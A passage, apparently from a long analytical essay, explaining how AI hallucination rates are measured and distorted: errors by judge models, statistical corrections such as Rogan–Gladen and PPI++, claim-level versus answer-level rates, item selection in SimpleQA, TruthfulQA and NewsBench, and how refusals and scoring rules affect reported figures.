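or about 13% for this judge. Below that the judge overstates the hallucination rate, and above it the judge understates it. As models improve, false alarms therefore make up more and more of the score. Valjakka and colleagues' judges also erred mainly towards flagging too much when their prompt asked for faithfulness.

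In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions covered by European heart guidelines, and had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check each claim against passages from the guidelines. The researchers reviewed by hand all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini flagged, and an internist confirmed the errors they considered genuine. Only 284 of the flagged claims contradicted the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini was mistaken about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or another edition of the guidelines.

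The internist also reviewed 100 claims that the judge had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. The researchers used this sample to estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. The judge had flagged 4.1% of all claims, while the estimated true error rate was about 4.9%. The judge's overall rate may have been roughly right even though half its flags were wrong, because it also missed many errors. But the number of missed errors could be from about 100 to 960, which puts the true rate between 2.5% and 8.4%.

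### Correcting the rate

If *s* and *c* are known, solving the equation for *p* removes the distortion:

*p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, (0.0531 − 0.03) / 0.77 gives the true rate of 3%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate *s* and *c* from claims that people have labelled, and small errors in *c* matter a great deal. With the same observed rate of 5.3%, the corrected rate changes as follows:

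| Assumed *c* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 4.2% |
| 97% | 3.0% |
| 96% | 1.7% |
| 94% | below zero |

An error in *s* does less damage. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% would give 3.4% or 2.7%.

A benchmark maker would need about 1,100 hand-labelled true claims to estimate *c* to within one percentage point. Many calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the estimator to correct a judge's verdicts on whether two items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The judge assessed 65,704 pairs, while the estimates of *s* and *c* came from 70 and 94 labelled pairs, respectively. The researchers included the uncertainty in these estimates in their confidence intervals, as anyone using the correction should.

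Confidence intervals that account for label errors can be wide. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Combining human labels with AI verdicts

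Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's overall bias without estimating *s* and *c*. Suppose a judge checks 100,000 claims and flags 5.3% of them. People then label a random sample of 1,000 of them and find that 3.2% are false, while the judge flagged 5.6% of that sample. The judge overstated the rate by 2.4 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 5.3 − 2.4 = 2.9%.

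A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

*p* = *h* + λ(*r*ₐₗₗ − *r*ₛₐₘₚₗₑ)

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people found false, and the two values of *r* are the judge's rates on all claims and on the sample. A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's rates, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

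A calculation for the judge in the earlier example shows that the weight matters. It assumes a true rate of 3%, 1,000 randomly chosen human labels, and enough AI verdicts that they add no sampling error.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±1.2 |
| PPI++, best weight (0.45) | ±0.9 |

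Only PPI++ improves on ignoring the judge, and the gain is as large as that from 500 extra human labels. The judge's many false alarms add noise, which PPI++ reduces by giving the judge less weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that earlier work also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

With a weaker judge, PPI++ barely narrows the margin of error, even at the best weight. If the judge's verdicts explain a share *R*² of the variation in the human labels, the margin can shrink by at most 1 − √(1 − *R*²). For the judge in the example, *R*² is 0.34 and the margin shrinks by 19%. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' labels on occupational tasks. *R*² there was at most 0.085, so the margin could shrink by only about 4%, and the researchers found no consistent improvement over human labels alone.

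Lee, Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with their own correction on Chatbot Arena. Human labels alone would have been more precise than any of the seven judges they tested, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

One practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works if false claims are more common in the labelled set than in the answers under test, provided that *s* and *c* are the same in both. A benchmark maker can therefore add extra false claims to the labelled set, or reuse the set later. By contrast, basic prediction-powered inference needs labelled claims that are representative of the ones the judge is scoring.

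### When the judge treats models differently

Both *s* and *c* can depend on which model wrote the answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists known biases of AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and for answers from the judge's own model family. A judge might also flag true claims more often when a model writes long, qualified sentences than when it writes plain ones.

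Suppose two models both have a true rate of 2%. The judge catches 80% of each model's false claims, but it passes 97% of one model's true claims and 99% of the other's. The observed rates are 4.5% and 2.6%. A researcher who corrects both with the average *c* of 98% will get 3.3% and 0.7%. The correction widens the spurious gap because it divides the observed difference by *s* + *c* − 1, which is less than 1 and gets smaller as the judge gets less accurate.

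Fiedler found a severe case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same *s* and *c* for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
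| Rogan–Gladen, separate *s* and *c* | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave high confidence to the wrong model. Estimating *s* and *c* separately removed that false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, where *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Stronger judges should reduce the problem, but it also appeared on mathematics questions, where the judge did better. The models were practically tied on those questions, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A benchmark maker who wants to compare models therefore needs human labels for each model's answers, which removes much of the saving from using an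 AI judge.

### From claims to answers

NewsBench reports hallucination rates by claim and by answer. In May 2026, Wilde and colleagues gave 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four models that could search the web. Newer models have since replaced all four. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answers with a false claim | Expected if errors were independent |
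|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

Averaged over the four models, about 3% of claims were false and 29% of answers contained a false claim. In its launch post, *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI used the answer-level rates, which sound much worse.

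Claude's claim-level error rate was a fifth higher than Grok's, but a slightly smaller share of its answers contained an error. The difference between the answer-level rates is small enough to be chance, since the margin of error for a gap between two such percentages is about ±2.4 points. The two models were therefore probably about equally likely to give an answer with an error.

If each claim in an answer of *n* claims has an independent chance *q* of being false, the chance that the answer contains at least one false claim is

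1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

This formula gives the last column of the table, and its estimates are too high for every model. One reason is that errors cluster. Two false claims make two answers wrong if they are in separate answers, but only one if they are in the same answer. Clustering is unsurprising because some questions are harder than others and one misunderstanding can produce several false claims. The actual figure is also lower because answers vary in length, while the formula treats every answer as having the average number of claims.

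If errors had occurred independently, Claude would have done worse than Grok by answer as well. Grok's longer answers alone therefore don't explain the change in order. Claude's errors must have been more concentrated, either in fewer answers or in shorter ones.

Wilde and colleagues calculate the share of false claims in each answer and then average those shares, so a claim in a short answer affects the result more than a claim in a long one. If one answer has one false claim out of two and another has none out of eighteen, this method gives a claim-level hallucination rate of 25%, whereas pooling all the claims gives a claim-level rate of 5%.

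*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports the number of unsupported claims in each answer, which shows how they cluster. The paper tests systems that search legal texts before answering. One system, which used GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the EU's data protection law. It made 97 unsupported claims, with 65 of them in 22 answers and none in 95 others.

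Their results also show that answer length can reverse a comparison between systems. On the same questions, a system using GPT-4 had a claim-level rate of 2.9%, against 4.7% for one using Mixtral, a weaker model. But 31% of the GPT-4 system's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 21% of the Mixtral system's. The GPT-4 system made more than twice as many claims per answer, 13.5 against 6.0, so it had more chances to make a mistake. A user who wanted a short reply with no errors would therefore prefer the Mixtral system, though GPT-4 would probably be the better choice for a detailed account.

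Clustering of claims within answers also makes claim-level rates less precise than they would be with the same number of independent claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. For 1,000 answers of 17 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.6, so the 17,000 claims give about the same precision as 6,500 independent ones.

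### False alarms in long answers

False alarms add up across the claims in an answer, just as they do across the parts of a split statement. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 16% of answers whose 17 claims are all true (1 − 0.99¹⁷). If it wrongly flags 3%, it will fail 40% of them, almost the rate NewsBench reports for Claude.

The published figures don't show how many of NewsBench's flags are false alarms. On the test set that Wilde and colleagues' specialists labelled, the judge's overall accuracy was 74% and the average of *s* and *c* was 75%. Since 20% of the test claims were false, *s* was about 77% and *c* about 73%. A judge with that *c* would flag at least a quarter of the claims in ordinary answers, but this one flagged no more than 4.30% for any model. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give Claude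 an impossible hallucination rate of about −45%.

The judge must therefore wrongly flag true claims much less often among ordinary claims than among the test claims. It flagged only 0.85% of all claims in ChatGPT's answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than that share of the true ones. Choosing doubtful claims for a test set lowers *c* because the true claims among them are also harder to judge, whereas adding false claims does not by itself change *c*. The specialists' rule of calling ambiguous claims true would lower the measured *c* further. To correct the published rates, Forum AI would need specialists to label a random sample of ordinary claims.

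The sample should cover each model separately. NewsBench's factuality judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also had the best factuality score. A judge that wrongly flagged two or three more true claims per hundred from the other companies' models would produce a lead of the same size. GPT-5.5's lead may well be real, though, since it is large and the judge could search the web.

### What a report should state

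A published hallucination rate is interpretable only if readers can tell what the benchmark maker counted and how often the judge was wrong. Fiedler gives a checklist for the statistical part. Together with the difference between claims and answers, it suggests that a report should state:

- Whether the rate is the share of claims or of answers, and whether a claim-level rate pools all claims or averages the share in each answer.
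- The average number of claims per answer and the distribution of errors across answers. OpenAI's factuality chart for GPT-5 gives part of this, with the share of incorrect claims, the share of answers with a major error, and the number of correct claims per answer.
- What counts as an error, including how the judge treats unproven claims.
- Which model served as the judge, and with what prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but two that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items.
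- The estimates of *s* and *c* for each model under comparison, with margins of error, the number of human labels behind them, and how the researchers chose the claims to label.
- Whether the published rate is the judge's raw count or a corrected estimate, and which correction the researchers used.
- A confidence interval that allows for clustering and for uncertainty about the judge. Researchers can get one by repeatedly resampling whole answers, not single claims, along with the human labels.

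If the human labels show that the judge is poor or treats the models differently, Fiedler advises researchers to make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

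## How the choice of claims and questions shapes reported rates

A benchmark's hallucination rate describes only the claims and questions that someone chose to include, so it can be far from what users experience even if every label is correct and the judge never errs. If the claims and questions are harder or more doubtful than what people normally ask about, the rate will be too high for ordinary use, and if they are easier, it will be too low.

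### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers look for claims that seem doubtful, matter to the public and are likely to spread, though each newsroom selects them differently. According to Markowitz and colleagues, Snopes picks topics mainly by reader interest, and *The Washington Post*'s column generally relied on readers' tips about suspected errors. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and drops those that prove accurate.

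As a result, most published fact-checks cover claims that turn out to be wrong or misleading. Lee and colleagues found that PolitiFact rated only 10.95% of the claims it checked between 2016 and 2022 True or Mostly True, compared with 28.65% at Snopes. Snopes's share may be higher partly because its readers ask about strange stories, some of which are true.

PolitiFact also collects each politician's ratings on a scorecard, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. Suppose two senators each make 2,000 checkable statements in a year, and fact-checkers check 40% of the false ones but only 1% of the true ones.

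| | Senator A | Senator B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| False statements checked | 40 | 80 |
| True statements checked | 19 | 18 |
| Share of checked statements that are false | 68% | 82% |

Both scorecards are far from the senators' real error rates. Senator B makes twice as many false statements as Senator A, but the scorecards make the difference look much smaller. If fact-checkers paid less attention to B and caught only 20% of B's false statements, B's scorecard would show 69% false (40 of 58), almost the same as A's.

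The distortion has a simple form. If fact-checkers check a share *a* of false statements and a share *b* of true ones, then

odds that a checked statement is false = odds that any statement is false × (*a* / *b*)

In the example, *a* / *b* is 40. Anyone who knew this ratio for a politician could calculate the real error rate from the scorecard, but nobody knows it because nobody has counted the statements that fact-checkers passed over. Uscinski and Butler's complaint that fact-checkers have no sound method for choosing statements is therefore more damaging to scorecards than to individual verdicts.

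Benchmarks made from published fact-checks, such as AVeriTeC, reflect these choices. A program that rated every PolitiFact claim below Mostly True would be right 89% of the time without reading any of them. A system's score on such claims is also weak evidence of how it handles the dates and place names that fill most AI answers. And because two organisations seldom check the same claim, adding or removing one organisation can change a benchmark's mix of claims considerably.

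The supply of published fact-checks is changing too. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The *Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after Kessler left in July 2025, and Meta had already ended its US programme that paid professionals to fact-check posts on its platforms. If fewer newsrooms check viral posts, a benchmark made from new fact-checks will contain different kinds of claims from an older one, and a model's score could change for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues also found that the number of fact-checks rose around the 2020 election and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the topics in a collection of fact-checks depend on the years it covers.

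### Questions chosen because models failed them

Benchmark makers who write their own questions often want them to be difficult. A common method is to try each question on an existing model and discard it if the model does well. This raises the reported hallucination rate, especially for the model used to filter the questions.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception. They tried the questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. The best model they evaluated gave false answers to 42% of the 817 questions, while a person with internet access gave false answers to 6%.

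In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it kept its form but no longer involved a misconception. The largest models, which had been among the least truthful on the original questions, did well on the altered ones. The 42% error rate thus fairly described how GPT-3 handled common misconceptions, but not how it answered questions in general. Lin and colleagues warned that their benchmark could overestimate or underestimate a model's truthfulness in actual use, since the questions did not come from users.

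*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the TruthfulQA questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered than on the filtered ones. Some of this gap may exist for every model, because the filtered questions could be harder in general. But filtering also selects for the particular weaknesses of the model used to filter. Suppose a model fails 10% of a pool of questions and the benchmark maker keeps only those. If the model's answers don't vary, its error rate on the benchmark will be 100%. A second model that also fails 10% of the pool, but on unrelated questions, will have an error rate of about 10% on it.

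Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly. It will fail about 990 of the 9,900 sound questions and appear to fail nearly all of the 100 faulty ones, because its correct answers won't match the reference. If the benchmark maker keeps only the failures, the share of faulty questions rises from 1% to about 9%. Benchmark makers who filter this way therefore need to check the reference answers more carefully than usual.

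### SimpleQA and its revision

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind SAFE, introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

Hired annotators wrote the questions and looked at four answers to each from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong, which is a fairly mild filter, since the other three could be right. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the answers differed. They also required sources from at least two websites and an answer that would not change over time.

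To estimate how many bad labels remained, the researchers had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that 28 revealed problems with the question or its reference answer, so they put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

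GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Although the filtering did not use Anthropic's models, they also scored low, which suggests the questions were hard for models in general.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports further problems with SimpleQA. For example, 119 of its questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all its answers were dates. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each step. This score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

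| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions with a shared source or similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
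| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Correcting the labels and accepting approximate numbers raised the score by 4.4 points. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 easy questions to leave more room for improvement, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The first and last scores are nearly the same, but a larger share of the errors on the new set comes from the model rather than from bad questions.

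The researchers removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) when they checked for conflicting sources, far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The researchers applied a different standard, but their earlier filtering may also have contributed to the gap. When choosing among similar questions, they had preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered incorrectly, and questions with faulty references would be common among those.

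The same preference may have affected the comparison between models. Three models scored significantly worse on the new version than on the original: GPT-4o, which was one of the filters, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are closely related to another filter. But the Gemini 2.5 models' scores hardly changed, so being related to a filter doesn't always lower a model's score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified when the benchmark came out in September 2025, and models have since improved at this kind of task. On a similar Google benchmark that December, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4%. Both benchmarks test recall without search tools. Models with search tools were already almost perfect on SimpleQA Verified in 2025, so scores without search are a poor guide to the error rate of a chatbot that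 can search.

### Well-documented topics and disputed answers

The second Google benchmark, FACTS Parametric, shows how several choices can push a rate in opposite directions. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and chose those on the least popular topics. They kept only questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page, then discarded any that at least one of five open-weight models answered correctly. Three annotators checked the remaining questions.

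Choosing unpopular topics and filtering against five models both raise the error rate. The Wikipedia requirement probably lowers it, because nearly every language model has trained on Wikipedia, while a model is less likely to know a fact that appears only in a local newspaper's archive. SimpleQA also relies heavily on Wikipedia, which is among the sources for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. These requirements make labels more reliable, but they exclude poorly documented subjects, where users would find it hardest to notice a mistake.

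The researchers used open-weight models as filters to avoid penalising any of the commercial models they planned to compare. This sensible precaution would have been useful for SimpleQA Verified, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers and graded the results. However, a panel of judges from three companies produced the same ranking.

Dropping questions on which annotators disagree usually lowers the error rate as well. Some of those questions are faulty, but others are just difficult. A simulation by Allen and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. They used the ratings of politically balanced groups of 26 laypeople to classify news articles as true or not true, and compared the results with the majority verdict of three professional fact-checkers. The groups were right 74.2% of the time when the simulated set contained only articles on which the professionals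 disagreed, and 82.6% of the time when it contained only articles on which the professionals were unanimous.

The professionals had disagreed on 105 of the 207 articles, so the laypeople's accuracy on the full set would be roughly 78%. A researcher who dropped the disputed articles would report an error rate of about 17% instead of 22%, even though the laypeople's judgments were the same. Dropping those articles would probably lower an AI judge's reported error rate too.

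The lower rate isn't necessarily less accurate, because on a disputed article the laypeople may have sided with the professional in the minority, who could have been right. But a benchmark without disputed items doesn't test how a system handles claims like the one about what "most states" say of the Security Council, which are common in political answers. If benchmark makers reported how many items they dropped, and the score on those items against the majority verdict, readers could see how much dropping them matters.

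### Test sets with extra false claims

Researchers testing a fact-checking system, rather than a model that writes answers, often add false claims to the test set because ordinary AI answers contain so few that a random sample would hardly test the system. This is why a fifth of the claims in NewsBench's test set were unsupported and most of the claims in DeepFact's test set contained an inserted error.

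Researchers choose the share of false claims in such a set, so it can't be used as a hallucination rate. The added claims also make a judge's flags look more trustworthy than they will be in practice. The judge in the earlier example caught 80% of false claims and passed 97% of true ones. When 3% of claims were false, only 45% of its flags were right, but on a test set with 20% false claims, 87% would be right.

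### Answers that say "I don't know"

Models sometimes decline to answer, and the hallucination rate depends heavily on how a benchmark maker counts these refusals. The results below are percentages from SimpleQA Verified, with the wrong-answer figures calculated by subtracting the published shares.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
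| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 45.9 |

Claude Opus 4 gave a wrong answer to 16.3% of all the questions, by far the lowest rate in the table, but it declined to answer two-thirds of them. Its hallucination rate on the questions it did answer was 46%, about the same as GPT-5's. The rate would probably be higher if it had to answer every question, because it presumably declined the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

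Both rates are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know how often the model will mislead them needs wrong answers as a share of all questions, while someone who has just received an answer needs them as a share of attempted questions. Neither rate measures how useful the model is. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. At best, 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

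The F1 score that Wei and colleagues and Haas and colleagues use is meant to balance these considerations, but it rewards guessing. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the score works out as

F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

One more attempt adds 1 to *A* in the denominator and, if the answer is correct, 1 to *C*. On average, this raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 50% can therefore raise its score on average by guessing whenever it is more than 25% sure, which is bad for anyone relying on the answer.

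Wei and colleagues recognised that the score encourages guessing and suggested an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal, and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *p* / (1 + *p*). With a penalty of 9 points, that chance must be above 90%.

Anthropic uses a version of this that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong, for a net score of about 33. The net score is helpful when a newer model becomes more willing to answer. Anthropic reports that, without access to sources, Claude Mythos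 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, while its net score was slightly lower. These results could truthfully be presented as either an improvement or a decline, depending on which figure was quoted.

### The same model on different questions

GPT-5 has results on several tests with very different questions, so it is possible to see how far its error rate varies.

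| Test | Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Obscure facts, without web search | 44% |
| FACTS Parametric | Less popular topics that five other models got wrong, without web search | 31% |
| FACTS Search | Questions that need a search, often in several steps | 13% |
| OpenAI's own test | Prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 7.3% |

The last figure, which Aigazine reported from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, is the share of answers with at least one major error. Only 1.1% of the individual claims in those answers were wrong. In JSFactCheckBench, which took its questions from rumours, the evidence refuted 21% of the claims with a clear verdict. Eleven models wrote the answers in that benchmark, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference.

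GPT-5's rate falls from 44% to 7% partly because of the choice of questions, but answer format, grading and web access also matter. The first three tests have short answers that are either right or wrong, while the fourth has long answers in which only major errors count. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post about the newer model, quotes a rate of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking from OpenAI's documentation and adds that browsing lowers GPT-5.2's rate. The 16.8% was therefore probably measured without browsing, and the 7.3% with it.

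These conditions can even change which model looks better. GPT-5.1 Thinking had a lower rate than GPT-5 Thinking in the figures the blog post quotes (12.7% against 16.8%), but a higher rate in the figures Aigazine reported (8.8% against 7.3%).

Companies don't always publish enough detail for readers to tell what a rate describes. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% later that day and back to 4.2% by the next evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run, which is a very large margin for a rate of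 4.2%.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gave barely any details about this test, not even the number of items. With 500 independent items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about ±1.8 points, and with 5,000, about ±0.6. Readers would also need to know how OpenAI chose the prompts. Even if every prompt came from a real user, the test wouldn't support an estimate for ordinary use if OpenAI had selected conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes instead of taking a random sample.

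### From a hard test to ordinary use

A rate on hard questions can be converted into an estimate for ordinary use if two other numbers are known, namely the error rate on ordinary questions and the share of hard questions in real use. If *h* is the error rate on hard questions, *o* the rate on ordinary ones, and *w* the share of use that is hard, the overall rate is

*r* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*o*

Suppose Model A gives wrong answers to 30% of hard questions and 2% of ordinary ones. If 5% of the questions users ask are hard, the share of all its answers that are wrong is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, about a ninth of its rate on a test of only hard questions. Model B is better on hard questions, at 20%, but slightly worse on ordinary ones, at 3%.

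| Hard questions as a share of use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 100% (the hard test) | 30% | 20% |

Model B scores much higher on the hard test, but Model A makes fewer mistakes overall unless hard questions make up more than about 9% of use. A historian asking about obscure officials might therefore do better with Model B, and someone asking for recipes with Model A. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real model because AI companies hold most of the records of what people ask.

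### Why hard questions are still useful

Hard tests are much better at separating models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Model A's 30% and Model B's 20%, a researcher would need about 290 hard questions. Detecting the difference between their 2% and 3% on ordinary questions would take about 3,800. At several dollars per label, the larger test could be too expensive for a small research group. Easy tests also become less informative as models improve, which is why Wei and colleagues created SimpleQA after models had mastered TriviaQA.

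Hard questions also expose failures that a random sample would miss. If a model makes a dangerous mistake about a drug once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. Researchers who ask about that drug may find the mistake in an afternoon. Fact-checkers choose doubtful claims for much the same reason, since a newsroom that checked a random sample of a senator's statements would spend most of its time confirming things nobody had questioned.

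The results just need a clear label, like the one OpenAI gives its tests of how the model responds to harmful requests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI built these tests from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The same warning would apply to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.
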